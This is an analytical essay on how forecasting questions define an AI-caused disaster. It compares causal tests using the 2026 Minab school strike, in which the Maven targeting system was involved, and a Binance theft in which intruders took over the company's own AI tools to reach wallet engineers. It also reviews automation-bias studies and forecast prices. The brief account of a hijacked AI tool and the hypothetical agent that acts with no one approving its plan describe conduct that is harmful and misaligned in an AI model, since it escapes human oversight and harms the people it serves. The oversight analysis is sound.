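The best reason to exclude AI assistance is to isolate loss of control. Someone who wants to know whether people can keep AI systems under control learns little from an attack in which the chatbot did what its users wanted. If such attacks count, a Yes could mean either that an AI escaped or that one helped a terrorist with research, and the two call for different responses. A developer might respond to the first by changing how it trains its models, and to the second by checking who its customers are.

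Another reason for excluding AI's help is that every modern disaster could otherwise count as caused by AI. Attackers will use AI to write code, translate documents and book travel, just as they already use computers, and people don't attribute disasters to computers for that reason. But this justifies only a threshold, such as the "substantial involvement" in the extinction tournament's definition, not the exclusion of all help. A question can ignore routine help such as booking travel and still count disasters in which AI solved a problem the attackers couldn't.

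The main reason to include assistance is that developers and governments already treat it as one of the chief dangers of AI. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with such weapons among its catastrophic risks. Both measures assume that AI assistance matters in addition to the attackers' decisions.

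If the safeguards failed and an attack killed 5,000 people, a question about AI disasters would probably still resolve No under the decision test. Anyone who used that question to judge the safeguards would wrongly conclude that they had not failed.

### A separate question about weapons

A question writer can ask about the two dangers separately. The weapons condition that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for 2050 requires only credible reporting that someone used AI to create a weapon able to kill 100,000 people. Nobody has to use the weapon, so there is no later human choice to argue about. The condition also doesn't require anyone to work out whether the makers could have built the weapon without AI.

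The condition's wording, "used to create", sets no minimum for the AI's contribution, so it could cover an AI that wrote a few lines of code. A government laboratory that used AI in designing a new nuclear warhead would arguably meet the condition, since nuclear weapons can kill 100,000 people, but forecasters would learn almost nothing from that about whether chatbots help terrorists. A secret program might also succeed without any credible report of it.

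The weapons condition is also only half of the question. The interviewee behind it had named an AI breaching a weapon system's security as an alternative warning sign, but McCaslin and colleagues joined the two topics with "and". For a Yes, at least two of three things must also happen in cybersecurity, such as a breach that kills or injures at least 100 people. Someone could use AI to build the weapon the interviewee feared, and the question would still resolve No if cyberattacks stayed rare. Forecasters who care about weapons would do better to treat the weapons condition as a separate question.

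Two other questions from the study handle assistance differently. One is about a war in which a state, not a terrorist group, kills at least 100,000 people with a contagious biological weapon. News reports or an expert panel must indicate that AI "played a major role" in developing the weapon. The question therefore counts assistance explicitly and sets a minimum for it, though a vague one. It also requires superforecasters to see at least a 5% chance that biological weapons will kill more than 500 million people in war by 2075, so it could resolve No even if an attack met the causal condition.

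The other question began with an interviewee who worried about 10,000 deaths due to an AI system, from either an unforeseen accident or a malicious actor. The finished version only requires artificial intelligence to be "the cause of death" of 10,000 people within a year. McCaslin and colleagues left out the words about malicious actors, which were the only sign that an attack by people could count.

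## Harms where AI recommends and a human approves

In the weapon case, the chatbot's help ends before anyone attacks. When an AI recommends a target, a diagnosis or a payment and a person approves it, the AI's help is part of the decision, because the AI selected what the person was asked to approve.

Suppose a system scans 10,000 buildings and recommends 50 for attack. An officer rejects five and approves 45. A human approved every strike, but the officer never looked at the other 9,950 buildings and would have approved different strikes if the system had ranked the buildings differently. The loosest reading of the decision test treats the system's choice of the 50 as a decision, and the stricter readings treat it as advice.

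The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Staying in the loop* (2016), ranked weapons by how much the human does. In order of decreasing control, a person can:

1. deliberate about a target before starting an attack,
2. choose from a list of targets that software suggests,
3. approve a target that software has selected,
4. veto the software's choice within a limited time,
5. do nothing, because the software selects and attacks by itself.

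An officer who has a few seconds for each target and approves nearly all of them hardly differs in practice from one who can only veto and lets the time for a veto run out, although having to approve each target formally gives an officer more control.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from just over 150 to at least 175.

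In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, the Maven Smart System helped American planners strike more than 1,000 targets. The system is a targeting platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the number of strikes as ten times what was possible before. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

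The US government has come close to admitting that it hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, but said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports both remarks. It also reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and US officials didn't answer the mission's requests for information.

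The Pentagon has investigated too. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold back the results until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon still hadn't released them on November 26.

Most of what the public knows about the AI's part therefore comes from anonymous officials. Some who were involved in the Pentagon's review spoke to Bloomberg, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation. The officials said that US databases still listed the compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although a wall apparently separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.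 Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

People had several other chances to notice the mistake. One analyst spotted changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

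These officials were in a position to know, but they may also have wanted to spread the blame. Outsiders can't yet check how much weight the Pentagon's report gives to AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The two accounts are compatible, because relying too much on a system is a human mistake.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Both claims could be true even if Maven recommended the school. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a check was evidently possible, but the software wasn't necessarily defective without it, because the customer may never have asked for one.

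Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the time, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If people had already put the Minab site among the candidates, as Bloomberg's officials said, the AI ranked the site but did not find it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They are probably right, but neither man described what the person who approved the target saw or how long that person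 looked at it.

### Minab under the rules

At $10 million per death, the 156 deaths come to $1.56 billion, enough to meet the damage threshold in Eterevsky's Manifold market. His example of a military strike involves "AI-lead military hardware", and the strike must be both "unintended by its operators" and avoidable under manual direction.

The example fits Minab badly because the missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to a target that people have set, and Maven is planning software. The other two conditions still help show what Eterevsky wanted to include.

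Whether the operators intended the strike depends on how one describes it. The people who approved the Minab target presumably meant to hit that building but didn't mean to hit a school. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident in an attack on the base next door. Eterevsky was probably thinking of a weapon that fires at something nobody told it to attack. In that sense the strike was intended, because people had approved the target.

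The comparison with manual direction is harder. The outdated record predated the AI's recommendation, and Semafor points out that human reviewers with the same information would have had little reason to doubt the target. American forces have also made such mistakes without an AI like this one. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

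However, Maven let the planners handle more targets. Suppose that without it they could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, and that the Minab site was as likely as any other to be among them. Its chance of being hit that day would have been about 10%. At 100 targets a day, the planners would have finished the same list on the tenth day, when the children would probably have been at home because of the war. So the building might well have been destroyed anyway, but the deaths probably would not have happened without Maven.

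This estimate is rough, because a supposed Revolutionary Guards facility might have been near the top of any target list, and planners can spend months preparing the first day of a war by hand. Even if the 10% is right, the result depends on the standard. A court that asks what was more likely than not would find that the children would have lived without Maven, but 10% is too high to count as "extremely unlikely" if the cut-off is 5%.

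A Yes on Eterevsky's market is therefore unlikely, but the market may resolve as N/A rather than No. He told traders that he would resolve a year as N/A if it included a borderline event and none that AI had unambiguously caused. The Minab strike is a good candidate for a borderline event, so the "in 2026 or earlier" part of the market could resolve as N/A if nothing clearer happened in 2026.

Under the malfunction test, Maven behaved unexpectedly in a literal sense, because some users expected it to flag old records and it didn't. But it apparently worked as designed, and the Metaculus questions exclude disasters due to human negligence. The UN mission wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", which makes a Yes resolution hard to defend.

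The mission also found that the United States acted "wilfully", a word it used to include recklessness, meaning that those responsible knew of a substantial risk and went ahead. A person can recklessly risk killing children without intending to kill them. A question that excludes only intended deaths could therefore count the strike, provided its panel also accepted that the AI caused the deaths.

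### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, as Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance described months of preparation that included a fake recruitment process and a tampered download for software developers. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company's own AI tools then helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

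Companies often approve an AI tool's actions in advance by giving it permission to read files or run commands. An intruder who takes over the tool can make it use those permissions without further approval from any employee, so there may be no single moment when a person could have refused.

The theft is more than six times Eterevsky's threshold, if stolen money counts as damage. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected tokens by October 31. That protects customers, but if Binance used its own funds, it took on the loss itself. Most traders would probably accept the $6.34 billion as a loss, even though Eterevsky excludes "zero-sum" market crashes that soon recover. A theft is also zero-sum in that the thieves gain what the victim loses, but the victim doesn't get the money back when prices recover.

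The harder requirement is that an AI must lead the cyberattack, and the attack must have been impossible without AI. People planned the Binance attack over several months. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

An earlier theft supports his view. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI also linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. They altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff saw a routine transaction while signing away control of the wallet. No AI recommended that transaction, but the staff's approval gave little protection because the attackers controlled what they saw.

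Eterevsky's market therefore very probably resolves No on the Binance theft. The hijacked tool did not control the whole plan, and the only doubt under the decision test is what it did do. If the hackers only used its access to move between computers, it decided nothing. If they told it to find a way to the wallet engineers and it worked out the route, it chose the means, and the loosest reading of the test would count the theft.

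Whether the theft counts as an accident also depends on how the intention test is worded. It was an accident by McCaslin and colleagues' definition of accidental damage, because Binance deployed the tool and didn't intend the theft, but not under the "nominal control" wording of their million-deaths question, because the hackers had taken control of the tool and intended the harm.

The table sets aside size thresholds and judges only the cause.

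| Test | Minab strike | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| Decision test, AI did any part | Yes, if Maven's recommendation helped to select the target | Only if the tool worked out some of the steps |
| Decision test, AI controlled the plan | No | No |
| Eterevsky's rules | Probably no, possibly N/A | Very probably no |
| Contribution test | Depends on the standard of proof and on whether the date matters | Probably no, since the hackers could probably have found another way in |
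| Malfunction test | No, because of human negligence | No, because people directed the attack |
| Intention test | Possibly yes, since nobody seems to have intended the children's deaths | Depends on whose intentions matter |
| Fault test | Probably no | No |

Under the fault test, the Minab strike resembles Carlini's bridge example, in which an engineer who approves a fallible AI's work takes the blame.

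### How often people override AI

If people regularly reject an AI's bad recommendations, their approval is good evidence that they made the decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and stop looking for evidence against it "automation bias."

Doctors show this tendency even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the other group. The physicians didn't have to follow the chatbot and could also use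 their ordinary references.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The main set had 40 mammograms, and the suggestions for 12 of them were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Without the wrong suggestions, they would presumably have classified many of those images correctly.

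People can become more likely to accept wrong recommendations when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. Those who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong put in less effort and were more likely to accept incorrect suggestions than those who only had to mark the errors. An officer who has to write a justification for each rejected target, but can approve one with a click, is in a similar position.

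Override rates vary widely between institutions. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings on their prescriptions. The warnings interrupted doctors who had already decided what to prescribe, and many were irrelevant, whereas accepting the Polish software's category was the quickest way to finish the case.

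Target recommendations resemble the Polish categories more than the drug warnings, since approval keeps the operation moving. But soldiers train for this work, and a wrong strike has graver consequences than a wrong category in a job center. The closest evidence is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Hardly any of the participants were officers choosing targets under pressure, so the study can't show what happened at Central Command, but it suggests that a short course on a new system could leave users trusting it too much.

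### When approval is a real decision

The campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, during the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes three requirements. First, people must make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for human control, and the people using it must be properly trained.

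*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two abstract conditions. Under "tracking", the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognize their own responsibility for the outcome. By these standards, the Minab strike failed on tracking, because the presence of a school made no difference to what the system recommended or what people approved. It is less clear whether the strike met the tracing condition, and the responsible person might be a commander who set the pace rather than the officer who approved the target.

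A forecasting question needs something easier to check. Four conditions cover most of what these writers want:

- Time: the reviewer can examine each recommendation before approving it.
- Independent information: the reviewer can consult evidence that the recommendation didn't rely on.
- Authority: the reviewer can refuse without needing permission or risking punishment.
- Record: somebody keeps a log of refusals and checks whether they were right.

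Time is the easiest part of a human review to measure. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied relying on the system in this way and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators in the Iran war had exceedingly little time to review intelligence. Spending half an hour of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working for 12 hours. Planners may have reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war, so the speed of the strikes alone doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing the target in Minab.

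More time would have helped little if the reviewers had only the old record. Maven's map outlines schools and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. If Maven took those outlines from the same databases, studying the map for longer would not have shown a reviewer that the building was a school. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong because of old records. A reviewer who consults only those records will catch none of the errors, while one who checks recent satellite images and catches 80% will miss four.

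Authority depends partly on what happens to people who refuse. Clerks in Poland had the power to change the software's result but rarely did, and reports on the system listed lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons. Before the Minab strike, the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, according to Torpey. An officer who delayed approving targets might have expected trouble, even if the rules allowed it.

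A log of refusals can show whether the authority is real, but a refusal rate is easy to misread. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

refusal rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer who refuses 80 of the wrong ones and 18 of the correct ones has a refusal rate of 9.8%. A lazy reviewer who refuses every tenth recommendation without reading it has a rate of 10%, but stops only about ten of the wrong ones. A refusal rate can also be low because the system is almost never wrong. Somebody therefore has to find out afterward which recommendations were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, made a related point to O'Connor. He thinks the biggest risk lies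 in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, not in whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

If these conditions aren't met, the AI did not necessarily make the decision. At Minab, people kept the outdated record, fed the site into Maven and decided how fast to strike. The officer's approval may have been empty because a commander had already made the real choice. A safer conclusion is that an empty approval shouldn't count as evidence against the AI's involvement. Whoever resolves the question still has to find that the AI selected the target, which is easier to establish if it searched a city by itself than if it ranked a list people had compiled.

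In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He also thinks the policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for bad systems. A forecasting question that resolves No whenever a human signed off has the same weakness, because an organization could change the answer by requiring someone to click a button.

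One could object that these conditions make the decision test a matter of degree. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes of review make an approval a decision rather than a formality, and a reviewer may have plenty of time but little information. The test was attractive because it seemed simple to determine who decided, but forecasters now have to predict how much time and information the reviewer will have.

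But how much people rely on AI recommendations varies under any rule, and a rule that ignores the variation hides it. European law shows how a court can deal with this. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied scores and left the decisions to lenders. In 2023, the European Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that dispute, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

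"Draws strongly" is still vague, but a forecasting question can use numbers. It could treat a recommendation as the AI's decision unless the reviewers had an average of at least ten minutes for each one, a separate source of information, and the power to refuse. Ten minutes is arbitrary, but so is a threshold of 100 deaths, which forecasters accept because they know it in advance. All three conditions should be required, because extra time can't make up for having only the same outdated record.

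Secrecy is harder to deal with than differences in the degree of human involvement. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public didn't know how long anyone had reviewed the target or whether they could have refused it. A ten-minute review threshold can't be applied if the only people with the logs won't release them, so a question that uses one also needs a default answer if the evidence stays secret.

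## How the choice of test changes the forecast

A forecaster can give different probabilities of "an AI disaster" without changing their view of the future, because each test counts a different set of events. A worked example needs a definite answer for each of the five cases, so suppose the missing facts are as follows.

- Weapon: the people couldn't have built it without the AI.
- Order: the agent made the whole plan, and nobody approved it.
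- Strike: the AI mistook a clinic for a barracks, nobody would have picked the target without it, and the officer approved the strike without checking.
- Crash: the AI misread the aircraft's altitude, although the airline had taken reasonable care.
- Building: an engineer reviewed the AI's drawings carefully but missed a subtle flaw.

The decision test column in the table uses the version in which the AI has to control the plan. The contribution column follows the extinction tournament's definition, the malfunction column follows the Metaculus criteria, the intention column follows the million-deaths question, and the fault column follows Carlini's "primary cause" rule. The percentages are made up.

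| Case | Chance by 2030 | Decision | Contribution | Malfunction | Intention | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 6% | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order | 5% | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strike | 8% | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Crash | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Building | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total that counts | | 10% | 24% | 5% | 13% | 4% |

In this example, at most one of the five disasters can happen, so the forecaster can add up the chances of the cases that count. The decision test gives 5% + 4% + 1% = 10%. With the same beliefs, the forecaster would answer 24% under the contribution test and 4% under the fault test. If more than one disaster could happen, the totals would be slightly lower, because addition counts a future with two disasters twice. For independent events, the contribution total would be about 22%.

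A looser decision test, which counts any disaster where AI played any part in the decision, also includes the strike, bringing its total to 18%. In this example, switching between the two versions of the decision test changes the forecast more than switching between the decision test and the intention test.

The test can also change which forecaster seems more pessimistic. Suppose a second forecaster gives 1% to the weapon, 4% to the order, 2% to the strike, 8% to the crash and 2% to the building. This forecaster's total is 14% under the decision test, higher than the first forecaster's 10%. Under the contribution test it is 17%, lower than the first forecaster's 24%.

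News also affects the totals differently. If better safeguards halved the chance of the weapon case, the first forecaster's contribution total would fall to 21%, but the other four totals would stay the same.

### Prices on Manifold and Metaculus

Real forecasting questions differ in much more than the test they use. Eterevsky's market is the best place to start because it has a separate price for each year. It had about 70 traders in 2025.

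| Disaster by the end of | Price in July 2025 | Price in late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

The prices for 2025 and 2026 fell as the months passed without a clear case, while the price for 2030 didn't move. All of these prices are from before the Minab strike and the Binance theft.

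Some of the detail is noise. The July prices on Manifold imply that if no disaster had happened by the end of 2028, the chance of one would be 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030. Hardly anyone can have believed in such a jump. By October, traders had moved the figures to a more plausible 17% and 24%.

Eterevsky's use of N/A also affects the prices. Traders get their mana back if a year ends in N/A, so they only need to consider the Yes and No outcomes. Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of a clear case, a 30% chance of only borderline cases, which would end in N/A, and a 50% chance of neither. The fair price is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%, although the chance of a Yes is only 20%. The more likely traders think N/A is, the more the price overstates the chance of a Yes.

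In January 2025, 136 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of the smaller malfunction event, with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, at 80%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 67% to 85%. The forecast for the larger event, with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, was 25% when Ånestrand surveyed the questions that year. He subtracted the second probability from the first to get a 55% chance of a disaster that reaches only the lower threshold.

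The Metaculus forecast is 80%, compared with 71% on Eterevsky's market, although the stricter Metaculus test should give a lower probability. Metaculus requires a malfunction and excludes negligence, while Eterevsky's rules count orders to an agent and skipped safety checks. The Metaculus question runs a year longer, which could explain most of the gap. If the chance of a disaster in 2031 is the same 24% that the October prices imply for 2030, Eterevsky's market would reach about 78% by the end of 2031. The stricter test has no visible effect on the forecasts, perhaps because Metaculus forecasters read "malfunction" loosely or because the two sites attract different people.

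Ånestrand compares two Manifold questions. The massive catastrophe market, which counts misuse, stood at 32% for a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. Scrooge McDuck's market on 100,000 deaths before 2029, which excludes authorized orders and requires the AI to have behaved badly, stood lower. Ånestrand thought this was probably because the first market includes malicious use by people and can resolve Yes on economic damage alone.

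Both reasons are plausible, but nobody can tell from the prices how much each contributes. A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and kills nobody would count in the first market but not in the second, whichever causal test is used. The first market also allows an extra year. Only 28 people had traded in the second, so a few confident traders could have set its price.

The other markets in McDuck's series had fewer than 15 traders each, and two of their prices were inconsistent. The chance of at least 10,000 deaths was 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 deaths was 55%, although any disaster with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000. A trader could have bought a Yes share in the 1,000-death market for 0.55 mana and a No share in the 10,000-death market for 0.44. At least one of the shares would have paid out 1 mana, but the guaranteed profit was only 0.01 mana per pair,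 and the trader might have had to wait until 2029 for it.

Differences of this kind can be larger than any plausible effect of the test. In Ånestrand's survey, two Manifold markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 13% and 5%, even though they describe nearly the same event. The 13% market, Yudkowsky's, resolves N/A before anyone knows the answer, so its traders bet on how the price will move. Metaculus forecasters gave only 2% to the extinction tournament's question, which has a generous but-for clause and asks whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. Wiping out humanity before 2030 would also meet that condition, so the Metaculus forecast should be at least as high as either Manifold price.

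Two more recent markets cover incidents in 2026. In May, Manifold traders gave a 25% chance to a loss of control that does more than $100 million in damage. In April, seven Manifold traders gave a 21% chance to an AI agent seriously damaging the company that deployed it, counting only companies worth more than $10 billion. The second market has an unusually clear intention test. It excludes any agent deployed to do damage, whether by a disgruntled employee or an outside hacker. But with so few traders, its price is weak evidence of how much that exclusion changes the forecast.

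### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has far more forecasters than these markets. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely it was that an "AI-driven event" would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%.

Assuming such an event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the median expert, this implies about a 16% overall chance by 2031 (62% × 25%), though multiplying two medians gives only an approximation.

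The panel's forecast is far below the 71% in Eterevsky's market and the 80% on Metaculus. One reason is that the panel's damage threshold is a hundred times as high as the one in Eterevsky's market, so a theft the size of Binance's would count there but not for the panel. On the other hand, the panel's threshold for deaths is lower and "AI-driven" seems to cover more kinds of cause, both of which should raise its forecast. The rest of the gap is presumably due to who was answering, since people who trade in a play-money market on AI disasters are unlikely to be typical forecasters.

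The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't define "AI-driven". It describes the larger catastrophe as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related". An epidemic that terrorists start with a chatbot's help is related to AI, but few people would say AI directly caused it. The institute publishes the question details separately, so anyone who quotes the 62% should check what the panelists saw.

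The pathways panelists mentioned suggest how much a narrower test would exclude. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks came up most often. The errors would usually count under the decision test if the AI was running the system, but the cyberattacks would count only if the AI led them. For military systems, the answer depends on what the officer did. Excluding events where AI only assisted would therefore remove some of the cyberattacks and most of the deliberate weaponization, which panelists mentioned less often, but probably not the largest group of events. However, panelists may have mentioned a pathway often without thinking it very likely.

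Suppose a third of the expected events drop out under a narrower test. The probability of 62% wouldn't fall by a third, to 41%, because over 24 years another event might well qualify instead. If the events happen independently of one another, the new probability is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>s</sup>

where p is the old probability and s is the share of expected events that still count. With p at 62% and s at two thirds, p′ is about 48%. For an unlikely event, the fall is nearly proportional. A probability of 3% would fall to about 2%. The choice of test therefore makes less relative difference to questions about small disasters over long periods than to questions about rare, very large ones.

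The institute also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
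| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about 67% of that risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30% with slow progress.

Suppose AI plays a part in every path to catastrophe, as some panelists believe, and the question counts any catastrophe that AI contributed to. AI's share of the risk would then be 100%. With rapid progress, the probability of an AI catastrophe could rise from 10% to 15%, which is the total risk. With slow progress, it could more than triple, from 2% to about 7%, the total risk implied by the 30% share.

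The definition thus matters more if progress is slow, because an AI that is only an assistant can contribute to a catastrophe mostly by helping people or by making mistakes that people rely on. A decision test would probably remove much of the 2% but a smaller share of the risk in the rapid scenario, where many of the catastrophes would involve AI systems that make their own plans. The institute didn't ask its panel to divide the risk this way, though the answer would be useful.

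### Forecasting each danger separately

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes close to a list of separate dangers, which might seem to avoid the problem of choosing a test because each reader could add up the ones they care about. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

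The risk categories overlap. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, which include deception, misalignment and weapons development. But another category on the list also includes the development and use of weapons. An attack with a pathogen that an AI helped design could belong to either category, and neither separates an AI that acts by itself from one that helps a terrorist.

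If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Manifold's massive catastrophe market, which has the same thresholds for deaths and damage, was at 32%. Part of the difference must come from overlap among the risks and part from the intangible harms, which the market doesn't count. Some may also come from the experts rating two dozen alarming topics in a row.

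Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, had similar difficulty with a table of possible precursors of existential risk. One commenter noted that a category overlapped with the AI row and wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI counted there.

The extinction tournament of 2022 had separate questions on AI and on pathogens. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a median of 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among biorisk experts for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. If the but-for clause applied, an epidemic that attackers could have started only with AI's help would count as both kinds of catastrophe, so adding the AI and pathogen figures would count it twice.

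### A narrower event with a higher probability

Measuring the effect of a causal test would require giving similar people the same question with only the cause changed. The closest thing to this experiment is an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Each was randomly given one of three questions about extinction. All three ask for the probability that something will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The table combines results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) and its 2025 journal version.

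| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about control describes a narrower event. If people can't control an AI and it wipes them out, advances in AI have caused their extinction. But advances in AI could also cause extinction without a loss of control, if people destroyed themselves with weapons that AI helped them develop. The control question leaves out most of those cases, much as the malfunction and intention tests do, so its probability should be lower. It was higher, and the medians in the 2022 survey were also 5% for the broader question and 10% for the control question.

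Psychologists have found this pattern elsewhere. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a California earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, which seems to make people judge it more likely. Researchers who read about "AI advances" may not think of loss of control at first, whereas the other wording reminds them of it.

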